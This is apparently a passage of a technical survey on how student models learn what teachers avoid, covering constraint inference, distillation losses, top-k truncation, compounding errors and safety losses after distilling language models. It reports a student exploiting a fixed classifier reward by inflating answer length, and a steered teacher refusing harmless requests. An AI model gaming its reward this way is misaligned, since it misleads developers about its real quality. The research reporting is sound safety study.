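A developer may not need bad examples to identify what an expert avoids if the expert has passed up a high-reward option. Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a known reward and look for the prohibitions that best explain an expert's behaviour in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert takes a path with probability exp(R)/Z, where R is the path's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted paths. Prohibiting a path that the expert never took reduces Z, which makes the paths the expert did take more probable.

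Suppose three routes lead to a village, with rewards of 3 for a short cut, 2 for the main path and 1 for a long detour. Without prohibitions, the expert should take the short cut 67% of the time and the detour 9% of the time. If the expert takes the main path on ten walks in a row, assuming the short cut is prohibited makes this record about 57,000 times as probable. Assuming the detour is prohibited makes it only 2.6 times as probable. The search therefore adds the short cut to its list of prohibitions first, then keeps adding prohibitions one at a time.

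Ten walks are strong evidence here because the reward is known. If we knew only the expert's choices, ten walks without the shortcut would show only that the expert takes it less than about 26% of the time. Scobee and Sastry tested the method in simulation and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

The method can't identify a danger when the dangerous action offers no reward. Stepping off a cliff has no reward, so the method doesn't need a prohibition to explain why the expert avoids it. If someone later leaves a valuable object at the bottom, a student that learned only the inferred prohibitions may jump. The method may also infer a prohibition where none exists, because an expert may avoid a short cut out of habit or not know about it.

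Assuming that the reward is known is also a strong assumption. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same demonstrations, so methods usually assume that the reward is observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data.

Other methods, called inverse reinforcement learning, infer the reward itself. In a common version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from the edge. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes adjusting the weights by comparing the features of the expert's behaviour with those the current reward would produce. If the expert stays further from the edge than the current reward predicts, the weight on distance goes up.

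Wiliński and colleagues apply a related idea to language models. They train a simple classifier to tell expert answers from the student's own, so nobody has to mark any answer as bad. The classifier uses eight features, including length, topic, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The student earns more reward the more the classifier scores its answers as expert-like, and the researchers retrain the classifier as the student changes.

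After ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 expert answers, the student beat its original version in 79.0% of comparisons, not counting ties. Further training with the inferred reward raised the win rate to 85.8%. DPO, which treated the expert's answers as preferred to the student's, reached 82.0%, and the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered the win rate to 73.8%, so the demonstrations contained useful information about how to weigh the features.

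The inferred reward was easy to exploit when the classifier stayed fixed. The classifier had learned that expert answers tended to be longer, and the student's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Retraining the classifier prevented this. But as Wiliński and colleagues note, the reward can detect only differences in the chosen features. The researchers had included harmlessness as one of those features. A developer who leaves out a feature that matters has the same problem as one who leaves a danger off a list.

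### Dangers that nobody listed

Teaching avoidances directly depends on someone knowing which ones to teach. A student can learn to avoid every failure it has been shown and still fail in another way. In the SafeDICE example, the student keeps away from the edge but crosses the loose stones.

Defenders of direct teaching can reply that the other signals have the same gap. A teacher's probabilities contain almost nothing about an action it never takes, and the chess student trained on values chose illegal moves because Stockfish had never scored them. Many of the worst dangers are also well known, and evidence of them accumulates without anyone causing new accidents. Jang and colleagues mention recordings from crashed cars and toxic answers reported by chatbot users. Developers can also add comparisons when they discover a new danger or find that a student has copied a teacher that accepts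 harmful requests.

A student may also generalise from the examples it has. Duan and colleagues' model gave less harmful answers to prompts it had never seen, and Burnwal and colleagues' students avoided hazards in new runs. But both tests used the same dataset or task as the training examples, so they show that a student can recognise new instances of a listed danger, not that it can recognise a kind of danger that isn't listed.

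Another reply is to list what is safe. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses ten runs by a cautious demonstrator and ten by a fast one who may break the rules. The student imitates the fast demonstrator as closely as it can while using only combinations of state and action that the cautious one might plausibly produce. This excludes unlisted dangers by default. The student met the cost limit on 31 of 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. A student simply penalised for departing from the cautious demonstrator's behaviour met it on 32, but earned lower returns on average in all three groups of tasks.

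A real wheeled robot trained with the new method reached the goal in all ten attempts without coming too close to an obstacle. It averaged 16.9 seconds, compared with 36.0 for a robot that imitated only the cautious runs. Seo and colleagues prove that if everything the cautious demonstrator might do is safe, an ideal version of the student has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. The actual student has no such guarantee, because its policy gives every action some probability.

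A list of safe actions also excludes good actions that the demonstrator never needed. If the cautious walker always had a clear path, the record contains no example of turning back. When a rockfall blocks the way, the list may contain nothing the student can do.

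## How much each training loss weighs actions the teacher almost never takes

Cross-entropy, forward KL, reverse KL and squared error are all lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. Real students don't match exactly, because they are too small or train too briefly, and the training loss then determines which mistakes remain.

### The push on an avoided action

With cross-entropy or forward KL, the gradient of the loss with respect to an action's logit is the student's probability for that action minus the target's. If the student steps off the cliff one time in twenty and the teacher almost never does, the gradient for that action is about 0.05 with either hard or soft labels.

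The two labels differ noticeably only when the student steps off about as rarely as the teacher, which steps off the −20 drop twice in ten million visits. If the student steps off one time in a million, the hard label pushes the action's logit down by 0.000001 and the soft label by 0.0000008. If the student steps off less often than the teacher, the soft label raises the logit. So a soft label never pushes the avoided action down harder than a hard label that names another action.

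Both pushes weaken as the student improves. If every action has its own independent logit, each halving of the student's probability takes about twice as many visits as the one before. Going from 1% to one in a million takes roughly 10,000 times as many visits as going from 1% to 0.5%.

Any advantage of soft labels for avoidance must therefore come from how the student generalises. A network computes all its logits from shared internal features, so soft labels that make turning back more likely on narrow paths may also change how it scores stepping off at an edge. The student that recognised 3s without ever seeing one benefited from this sharing, but sharing can also do harm. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The general benefit of soft labels is not certain either. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that random controls often matched or exceeded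 the improvements in accuracy and loss that researchers attribute to distillation.

### Two mistakes on the cliff

Suppose one student steps off the edge 1% of the time and otherwise chooses actions in the same proportions as the teacher. A second student never does anything dangerous but swaps the teacher's probabilities for walking on and walking slowly.

The first student gives each safe action 0.99 times the teacher's probability, so its forward KL is −ln 0.99, or 0.010. All of this comes from the missing 1% of safe behaviour, since forward KL multiplies the term for stepping off by the teacher's tiny probability of doing so, which leaves almost nothing. The loss would be the same if the student spent that 1% sitting down, provided the teacher almost never sits down either. The second student's forward KL is (0.615 − 0.373) × 0.5 = 0.121, where 0.5 is ln(0.615/0.373).

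| Measure | Steps off 1% of the time, drop of −20 | Steps off 1% of the time, drop of −100 | Swaps the two safe actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.121 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.030 |
| Reverse KL | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.121 |
| Squared error on the scores | 474 | 10,359 | 2 |
| Expected value lost | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.24 |

The last row shows how bad each mistake actually is. At the fatal drop, stepping off 1% of the time is more than four times as bad as the swap, but forward KL penalizes the swap twelve times as much as stepping off. A student too small to avoid both mistakes would therefore get a lower forward KL by occasionally stepping off than by making the swap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of teacher and student from the midpoint between them, has the same fault.

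### Reverse KL

Reverse KL weights each action by the student's probability:

Reverse KL = Σ q(a) [ln q(a) − ln p(a)]

A student that often takes an action the teacher almost never takes therefore pays heavily. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) separates the loss into a term for fitting the teacher and a term for the student's entropy. For the cliff teacher, ln p(a) is the action's value divided by the temperature, minus a constant, so

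T × reverse KL = (teacher's expected value − student's) + T × (teacher's entropy − student's)

The swap leaves the entropy unchanged, so twice its reverse KL exactly equals the 0.24 of value it loses. Stepping off 1% of the time makes the student's behaviour slightly more varied, which lowers the reverse KL slightly. At −100, twice the reverse KL is 1.00, close to the 1.10 of value lost.

This works because the cliff teacher's scores are action values. In a language model, however, reverse KL penalises a harmless misspelling as heavily as a dangerous word with the same probability.

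*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the gradient of reverse KL on the logit of action c:

q(c) × [ln(q(c)/p(c)) − reverse KL]

The next table applies it to the half-trained student, which gives the four actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. A positive number means training lowers the logit.

| Action | Forward KL, either drop | Reverse KL, drop of −20 | Reverse KL, drop of −100 |
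| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk on | −0.115 | −0.415 | −1.415 |
| Walk slowly | 0.027 | −0.221 | −1.021 |
| Turn back | 0.039 | 0.043 | −0.057 |
| Step off | 0.050 | 0.593 | 2.493 |

With reverse KL, the push against stepping off is about 12 times as strong for the −20 drop and 50 times as strong for the −100 drop. In the last column, training further raises the logit for turning back, even though the student already turns back more than four times as often as the teacher. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) explains that reverse KL suppresses an action the student overuses only if that action's ln(q/p) exceeds the total reverse KL. At the fatal drop, the total is so large that only stepping off meets this condition, so training corrects the worst mistake first.

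Reverse KL is much weaker than forward KL at teaching a safe action the student rarely takes. Suppose a path crumbles, and the teacher turns back 90% of the time and walks on 10%, while the student turns back once in 10,000 visits. Forward KL raises the student's logit for turning back with a gradient of magnitude 0.90. For reverse KL the magnitude is only 0.001, because the gradient is scaled by the student's own probability of turning back. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* stresses that this limits how fast the student learns in a fixed amount of training, but doesn't change which student the loss favours in the end. Still, avoiding a danger often requires doing something else in time, and the student may not learn to do so before training ends.

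Comparisons on ordinary tasks give mixed results on whether forward or reverse KL is better. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* trained Llama students with 1 billion parameters on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Accuracy with forward KL was between 71% and 73% for every learning rate and source of training text. With reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%, depending strongly on the learning rate. Wang and colleagues found that reverse KL did slightly better with a Qwen student of 3 billion parameters, scoring 52.9 against 51.9, while forward KL did much better in mathematics, scoring 53.5 against 47.7. All these scores measure correct answers, so students with similar scores could still differ greatly in how often they do something the teacher avoids.

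Developers also often estimate reverse KL with little compute. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) describes a version that draws one token from the student and compares the two models' log-probabilities for that token alone. A student that gives 1% probability to an action the teacher almost never takes would then incur the large penalty on only about one visit in a hundred.

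### Matching the scores directly

A student that steps off 1% of the time gives that action a score of about 1.8, just below its score for turning back. The squared error on its scores is therefore 474 if the teacher scores stepping off at −20, for a broken leg, and 10,359 if the teacher scores it at −100, for a fatal fall. Swapping the scores of the two safe actions gives a squared error of only 2.

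Squared error keeps training the student on how bad an action is after the student's behaviour is already safe. Suppose the student has lowered its score for the fatal step to −30. It now steps off about once in a billion visits, so the gradient from a soft label is about a billionth. Squared error continues to correct the score because it is still 70 too high. With soft labels alone, a student could stop near −30 and never learn how the fatal fall differs from the broken leg.

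The drawback, as with the Atari students trained on action values, is that the loss gives little weight to small gaps between good actions. Predicting −90 for the fatal fall adds 100 to the loss, fifty times as much as the swap, though the student would behave almost identically in this state.

A student whose logits are all 50 higher than the teacher's behaves identically to the teacher but has a large squared error. Subtracting each model's average logit before comparing the logits removes this problem.

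### Raising the temperature

Hinton and colleagues show that soft-label training turns into logit matching as the temperature rises. If z(c) and v(c) are the student's and teacher's logits, and both models use temperature T during training, the gradient is

(q(c) − p(c)) / T

At a high temperature, exp(x/T) is close to 1 + x/T. If each model's logits average zero, the gradient becomes approximately

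(z(c) − v(c)) / (N T²)

where N is the number of actions. This is the gradient of a squared error between the logits, scaled by a constant. The temperature therefore lets a developer choose how much a very low score matters. The table shows how many times as much stepping off 1% of the time costs as the swap, with forward KL computed at different temperatures. Both students still act at a temperature of 2.

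| Training temperature | Drop of −20 | Drop of −100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 68 | 233 |
| High-temperature limit | 178 | 3,885 |
| Ratio of expected value lost | 1.2 | 4.5 |

In this example, no single temperature gives the right weight to both a fatal drop and one that breaks a leg. A temperature of 5 gives nearly the right weight to the fatal drop, but almost as much to the leg-breaking one. At 20, the loss clearly separates the two but gives both too much weight.

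Hinton and colleagues also doubt whether very negative logits are worth matching. The loss that trained the teacher hardly constrains them, so they may be mostly noise. Once a classifier gives an answer a probability of one in a billion, further training barely changes that answer's logit, and whether it ends at −20 or −40 may be an accident. But these logits may also carry useful knowledge, and Hinton and colleagues treat which effect is larger as an empirical question.

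Their own experiment suggests that the best temperature depends on the student's size. On handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that a very small student does better when it ignores the lowest logits. These experiments measured accuracy on digits, where no wrong answer is worse than another. If the logits are well-measured action values, noise is less of a concern, and ignoring the lowest ones means ignoring the worst outcomes.

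### What the top tokens leave out

Everything so far assumes that the loss includes the avoided action. When a developer stores only the teacher's k most probable tokens, the loss usually leaves that action out, and the effect on the student depends on a small choice in the code.

Suppose k is 3 in the cliff example, so the record omits stepping off. If the developer rescales the teacher's three probabilities but leaves the student's unchanged, stepping off 1% of the time still adds 0.010 to the loss. *D²-OPD* (2026) recommends this and explains that it works because one part of the loss moves the student's probability onto the listed actions and another matches the proportions among them.

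If the developer rescales both models' probabilities, the first part of the loss disappears, and the loss depends only on the proportions among the three safe actions. A student that steps off 99% of the time has a loss of zero if it divides the remaining 1% in the same proportions as the teacher. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this loss has no gradient in the directions that would correct such an error, and conclude that rescaling is not a safeguard.

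In one experiment, a Llama student with 1 billion parameters was trained on the top 256 tokens of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher gave all other tokens a combined 2.2% of its probability. After 500 steps, the student gave them 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on the full distribution. Adding ordinary cross-entropy on the training text reduced the 7.8% to 5.4%. Most of the student's probability outside the top 256 fell on common word fragments such as "re" and "un", which poses little danger.

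*When Top-K Misses the Decision* examines an action that a teacher really avoids. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained one student from two teachers, one that calls software tools and one that answers users directly. For the second teacher, the token that opens a tool call had an average probability of 6 in 100 million, about a third of the walker's chance of stepping off the −20 drop. That teacher's 32 most likely tokens held 99.99% of its probability but included the tool-call token for only 0.4% of prompts. The average push against the tool-call token was 0.041 when the loss covered the full vocabulary and 0.000002 when it covered only the top 32 tokens. Even with the top 256, the push was only about half as strong as with the full vocabulary.

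The student trained on the top 32 tokens made tool calls in 14.2% of the cases that needed a direct answer. Shen and colleagues then added the missing token to the list, with the teacher's exact score. Adding it only at the start of each answer barely helped, because the student made its calls later in the answer. Adding it at every position cut unneeded calls to 3.7%. Adding a different token with a similar teacher probability changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the improvement didn't come just from the longer list.

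An unneeded tool call is a minor fault, but the experiment shows that the teacher's score for an action it almost never takes can change what a student does. The exact score probably didn't matter, because the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which hardly distinguishes 6 in 100 million from zero. The student changed because the loss now included its own probability for that token. The repair also reduced the share of necessary tool calls that the student made from 91.5% to 79.1%.

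Developers can include such tokens without knowing them in advance, because an action the student is likely to take by mistake is usually among the student's own most probable actions. When Shen and colleagues combined the teacher's top 32 tokens with the student's, the push returned to 0.041, with an average of only 38 tokens per position.

Another fix adds one artificial token, which Anshumann and colleagues call a ghost token, to hold all the probability outside the list. Using it with the top 50 tokens closed 59% of the gap in loss between ordinary training and full distillation, while the top 50 alone closed 5%. Huang and Wei use the same idea with reverse KL. For one pair of models, replacing the rescaling of both distributions with this method raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 68.8% to 77.9%.

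The extra token doesn't show how probability is divided among the actions it combines. If the cliff record keeps only the two best actions, it combines turning back and stepping off into one entry with a probability of 0.011. A student that steps off 1.1% of the time and never turns back matches the record perfectly.

Sampling tokens from the teacher's distribution, as Anshumann and colleagues do, still preserves the downward push on the student's probability for every action. An avoided action almost never appears in the sample, so its target is nearly always zero, and the full probability the student gives it counts against it. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) combines exact probabilities for the top tokens with a sample of the others. In a test with an artificial vocabulary of 200 tokens, its average gradient was within 0.2% of the full gradient, while rescaled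 top-k was off by 63%. The student doesn't learn from either kind of sampling how severe a very rare mistake would be.

The missing scores can be recovered exactly, but only from a much longer list. A language model typically computes its logits from a hidden state of d numbers, and Khanbayov and Kurban confirm that d + 1 of the scores are enough to work out the rest. For one 8-billion-parameter teacher, that means 4,097 scores. The lists they found in published studies were between 14 and about 500 times too short. Storing the hidden state takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for all the logits.

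### Putting the cost back

A developer who has action values can use the expected value lost (the last row of the first table) as the loss. If the student steps off 1% of the time, the push is 0.29 against the −20 drop and 1.08 against the −100 drop, compared with 0.01 from forward KL. The push still shrinks as the student steps off less often, but it stays proportional to the harm.

A simpler approach gives more weight to dangerous states. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks, weighting each state by the gap between the value of following the teacher and the value of the worst action. If the teacher always walks on at the cliff, that state would get a weight of 30 or 110, depending on the drop, while an open path where the worst action is worth 8 would get a weight of 2.

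In one constructed task, ranking policies by how rarely they disagree with the teacher puts a policy that earns no reward above one that earns almost the maximum, while ranking them by how little value they lose reverses the order. In experiments, the weighted method produced a decision tree with fewer than 1,000 nodes that played a version of Pong perfectly, and its trees were about a tenth the size of those from unweighted imitation.

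When the teacher supplies only probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of those probabilities as values. In the cliff example, this gives weights of 15 and 55, which preserve the difference between the drops. A record of only the top tokens would lose that difference. However, each weight applies to a whole state, so walking slowly at the edge counts as much as stepping off. Ross and Bagnell avoid this by using the cost-to-go, which assigns a separate cost to each action.

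Adding values to a loss doesn't help with actions the teacher almost never takes if the loss still multiplies those values by the teacher's probability of taking each action. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) starts from forward KL and weights each teacher action by its advantage, which is how much the action raises the student's expected reward. This may stop a student from copying the teacher's unhelpful choices. But an action the teacher takes eight times in 10²⁵ still contributes almost nothing to the loss, however bad its advantage.

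Developers can also keep costs separate from the imitation. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student has a second output that predicts each action's immediate cost, and the program subtracts a multiple of that cost from the action's logit. If the predicted cost of stepping off is 5 and the multiplier is 2, the logit falls by 10, which reduces the odds of stepping off by a factor of about 22,000. The multiplier is zero during training, so a developer can raise it afterwards to make the student more cautious without retraining it. But the cost output learns only from actions that someone took, so its prediction for a step nobody has taken is an extrapolation.

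## Whether the student is taught in the situations where danger arises

Every training loss measures mistakes only in states that appear in the transfer data. A student could receive the teacher's full value vector at every step of a path well away from a cliff and still learn nothing about what the teacher would do at the edge. The student might later reach the edge through its own mistakes, or someone might take it there, as a user does by sending a language model a harmful request.

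### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a teacher always keeps to the middle of a path, and a student trained on its recorded walks strays onto the verge once in a thousand steps. The recorded walks never show what to do from the verge, so suppose every later step is wrong too. The student then averages about 4.9 wrong steps on a walk of 100 steps and about 18.8 on a walk of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the total because a longer walk gives the student more chances to stray and more steps to get wrong afterwards. If the student always got straight back onto the path, it would average only 0.1 wrong steps on the shorter walk and 0.2 on the longer one.

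Researchers call these compounding errors. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell used a three-state example to show that a copying student's loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

The best-known remedy is DAgger, in which the teacher labels the situations the student gets into. After each round of labelling, the student retrains on the teacher's original record and all the labels so far. A student that strays onto the verge in one round can therefore learn in the next how the teacher would get back. The camera-based driving students learned from Roach in this way.

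How much DAgger helps depends on whether the student can undo its mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures this with a recoverability parameter, μ, the most value a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards. Let n be the number of recorded or labelled walks, H the number of steps in each, and R the range of the total reward. The standard guarantee for copying the record allows a loss proportional to RH/n, while DAgger's allows one proportional to μH/n. If a step onto the verge loses at most 1 and the whole walk is worth 100, DAgger's limit is a hundred times lower. At a cliff, one step can lose everything the walk is worth, so μ equals R and the two limits are the same. A label at the edge may still save the student in practice, provided the student reaches the edge during training without going over.

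### When a record of the teacher is enough

Foster and colleagues also prove that copying the record can do much better than the standard guarantee. Their student minimises the cross-entropy on the teacher's recorded actions. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same state, the student's extra loss is at most proportional to

R × ln|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the student's network can represent. The length of the task doesn't appear.

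The older analysis counts wrong steps and assumes the worst about what follows each one. Foster and colleagues consider whole walks instead. A policy that would leave the teacher's route on 1% of walks gives the recorded walks a lower probability than the teacher's policy does. With enough walks, this difference becomes obvious, however many steps each walk has. Training therefore limits the share of walks that contain any departure, and each of those walks can lose at most R.

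For this to work, the student must be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly. It must also use the same network at every step, because a student with a separate policy for each step would learn each one from only one example per walk. Finally, the range of the total reward must not grow with the length. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the length. Teachers that choose at random are harder to copy. If they can also earn rewards at every step, the loss must grow with the square of the length in the worst case, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that DAgger needs.

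In tests with a simulated walking robot, students fell no further behind their teacher on tasks of 500 steps than on tasks of 50. In an Atari game they did slightly better on longer tasks, and in text generation the length made little difference, though the results were less clear.

The guarantee gives limited protection against rare dangers. If the network can represent a million policies and the record contains 10,000 walks, up to about 0.14% of the student's walks may include a departure, ignoring constants. If the departure is a fatal step, that is up to about 1,400 deaths in a million walks. The guarantee also applies only under the conditions of the recorded walks, so it doesn't cover a coast where the teacher never walked.

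### Who chooses the states

*Distilling Policy Distillation* points out that a teacher may have learned during training to handle many situations that it now rarely enters, especially if it almost always takes its best action. A record of its behavior therefore often leaves out some of what it learned. If the student acts instead, it enters some of those situations and receives the teacher's probabilities there.

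The researchers tested this in 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds by training students on states from the teacher's movements, the student's own movements or random ones. Students that trained on states from their own movements matched the teacher well in the states they visited when acting alone.

Training is less predictable when the student chooses the actions, because the states it trains on change as it learns, and the usual update no longer follows the gradient of any fixed loss. In simple cases the student still converges to the teacher. But if it also learns from rewards, it can cycle forever without converging, so the researchers add a correction to the reward to prevent this.

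Training on the states a student chooses also leaves gaps. A student that always turns inland early gets no labels at the edge, so its training gives no evidence about what it would do there.

### Inferring values from the teacher's choices

Foster and colleagues assume that the student can copy its teacher exactly, which a much smaller network usually can't. Viano and colleagues assume only that the student can represent the teacher's action values. They prove that a record of the teacher's behaviour is then not enough, because without further assumptions the data that any method needs must grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the policies the teacher might have. They also show that one important class of value-based methods can fall short of the teacher even with unlimited recordings.

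A student that aims only for the teacher's total reward need not follow the teacher's route. Suppose an inland path and a coastal path to a village are worth the same, and the teacher always goes inland. The student may take the coastal path, where it has no record of what the teacher would do.

Their method, OVI, lets the student ask. It rests on a standard identity for the difference between the teacher's expected total reward and the student's:

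Difference = Σ E[ Σ (p(a) − q(a)) Q(x, a) ]

The inner sum runs over the actions in state x, where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities and Q is the teacher's action values. E averages over the states the student reaches at a given step, and the outer sum adds up the steps. The student can estimate p by querying the teacher in those states, but Q is unknown. OVI therefore searches a set of candidate value functions for the one under which the student's current choices lose most, then shifts the student towards actions with higher values under that function. It repeats this many times for the first step of the task, fixes the result, and moves on to the next step. Fixing the earlier steps keeps the states at each step the same while the student learns what to do there.

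In the cliff example, suppose the fall breaks a leg under one candidate and is fatal under another. A student that steps off 1% of the time loses 0.30 under the first and 1.10 under the second. OVI trains the student against the larger loss, so the student can learn to keep away from the cliff without finding out how bad the fall is.

The guarantee may require many questions. The limit on their number grows with the fourth power of the reward range, so widening the range from 30 to 110 to allow for a fatal fall multiplies the limit by about 180. Halving the permitted loss multiplies it by 16.

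In simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues used a teacher network 64 units wide and tested progressively narrower students. The interactive methods had ten rounds of questions, and the others had ten recorded runs. OVI earned higher returns than plain copying, DAgger and an earlier value-based method that used only recordings, and its lead was largest when the student was much smaller than the teacher. These are average returns, so they don't show how often a small student did something disastrous. The student also has to act while it learns, so training on dangerous tasks again has to happen in a simulator.

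### Refusals lost on harmless data

For language models, the avoidance that researchers test most often is refusing harmful requests. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, normally as judged by another language model. A high rate after distillation may mean that the student never learned from its teacher to refuse, or that it already refused such requests and lost that behavior. Researchers can tell which happened only if they also test the student before training.

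In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three safety-trained students, trained them on about 15,000 harmless instructions, and found losses in safety. The training gave equal weight to cross-entropy on reference answers and forward KL from a larger model of the same family. The teachers had also had safety training, but none of the instructions called for a refusal. If the teachers' refusals can pass to a student through unrelated prompts, the effect was too weak to prevent these losses.

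The researchers also varied the format of the training text. A chat format marks the user's and assistant's turns with special symbols, and a plain format omits them. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, with all tests in the chat format.

| Student and test | Before training | Reference answers only, chat format | With teacher's probabilities, chat format | With teacher's probabilities, plain format |
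| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Distillation in the chat format raised the rate in every row, and more than tripled it for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Only some of the increase came from the teacher's probabilities. They made Llama much worse on HarmBench, but ordinary training on harmless answers, without the probabilities, weakened refusals about as much for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and Qwen on both tests.

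Training in the plain format did less damage, but it also hid some of that damage. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the students in the plain format, the Gemma student trained in that format gave harmful answers to 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% before training.

Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different formats, which removed most of the damage. Llama's HarmBench rate was 11.4% when only the teacher used the chat format and 13.4% when only the student did. They conclude that the student's format matters most, but Llama's figures suggest that the damage depends on the formats matching, since the rate was high whether both used the plain format or both used the chat format.

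The researchers measured the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. After chat-format training, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.75 with the original, where 1 means no change. After plain-format training, the similarity was at least 0.97 for all three students. Changes in this direction can't fully explain the HarmBench results, because Llama's rate more than doubled after plain-format training even though its direction hardly moved.

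### Less safe students from a safe teacher

Adding dangerous requests to the transfer data doesn't guarantee that a student keeps its refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to 28,190 safety-related prompts in ten languages and trained three students on the text. OpenAI doesn't release this teacher's logits, so the students had only hard labels. The test used 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, including four from the training data. The teacher answered 3.1% of the test prompts harmfully.

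| Student | Before training | Trained on all the teacher's answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became less safe after training on the full set of answers, although Llama's change in repeated runs could have been due to chance. Over those runs, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, both clearly worse than before. Three larger students also became less safe, by 8.4 percentage points at 13 billion parameters, 6.8 at 12 billion and 0.9 at 14 billion.

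Zhang and colleagues consider forgetting the main cause, because narrow training can erase what a model learned earlier. Llama's score on school mathematics, for example, fell from 70.4% to 62.6%. They also blame answers that are harmless but come close to a dangerous subject, such as a careful account of a controversial event. A language model classified about a third of the teacher's answers as this kind and 57% as simple refusals. The researchers suggest that these borderline answers blur the student's distinction between safe and unsafe requests, and that students may also magnify the teacher's few faults.

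The last column of the table suggests that the borderline answers mattered. Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started, so they can acquire some avoidance from a teacher's text. Gemma still lost more than it gained. But the filter also made the dataset much smaller, so some of the improvement could come from less training. The mathematics scores stayed low, which suggests that the students were still forgetting other things.

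A student can seem to lose an avoidance it never had, as happened with Qwen in Swahili. The training data contained no Swahili, and before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in that language were irrelevant or made no sense. After training, its answers were more often coherent and more often harmful. Qwen had seemed safer before training partly because it was unable to answer.

Zhang and colleagues cite evidence against their own expectation that logits would work where text failed. *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that soft labels, logits and text can all make students less safe. The damage was reportedly 50% greater with logits than with text alone. The paper links this to students' greater uncertainty on safety tests and to unexpected shifts in meaning.

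This doesn't show that logits contain less information about what a teacher avoids. Logits are a richer signal, so each example may change the student more and overwrite more of its earlier training when the examples don't show what the teacher avoids. Llama's HarmBench results after training on harmless examples fit that explanation, but Qwen's don't.

### Correcting the student's own answers

A teacher's refusals show the student only how to continue a response that has begun as a refusal. If the student starts to comply with a harmful request, it produces partial responses that those refusals don't contain. On-policy distillation can supply the teacher's scores for these partial responses. *PolicyAlign* (2026) pairs it with reverse KL because the aim is to stop the student from giving probability to unsafe text, not to reproduce every good answer.

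Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, made a teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to a model's internal activations. The student, an unmodified copy of the model, wrote eight answers to each of only 100 harmful requests. The researchers used reverse KL to compare the student with the teacher on 50 tokens associated with refusal. The attack success rates below are averages over seven tests, and the ability scores over five tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and programming.

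| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ability before | Ability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The teacher refused harmless requests too, but the students still answered them. Qwen2.5's win rate on ordinary instructions, for example, fell only from 96.0% to 94.0%. The students had trained only on harmful requests, so their training included no examples of the teacher refusing harmless ones. The restriction to 50 tokens may also have helped.

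These models already refused most harmful requests, so the results show that a small amount of on-policy training can strengthen an existing avoidance. They don't show whether training on the same teacher's written refusals would have worked as well.

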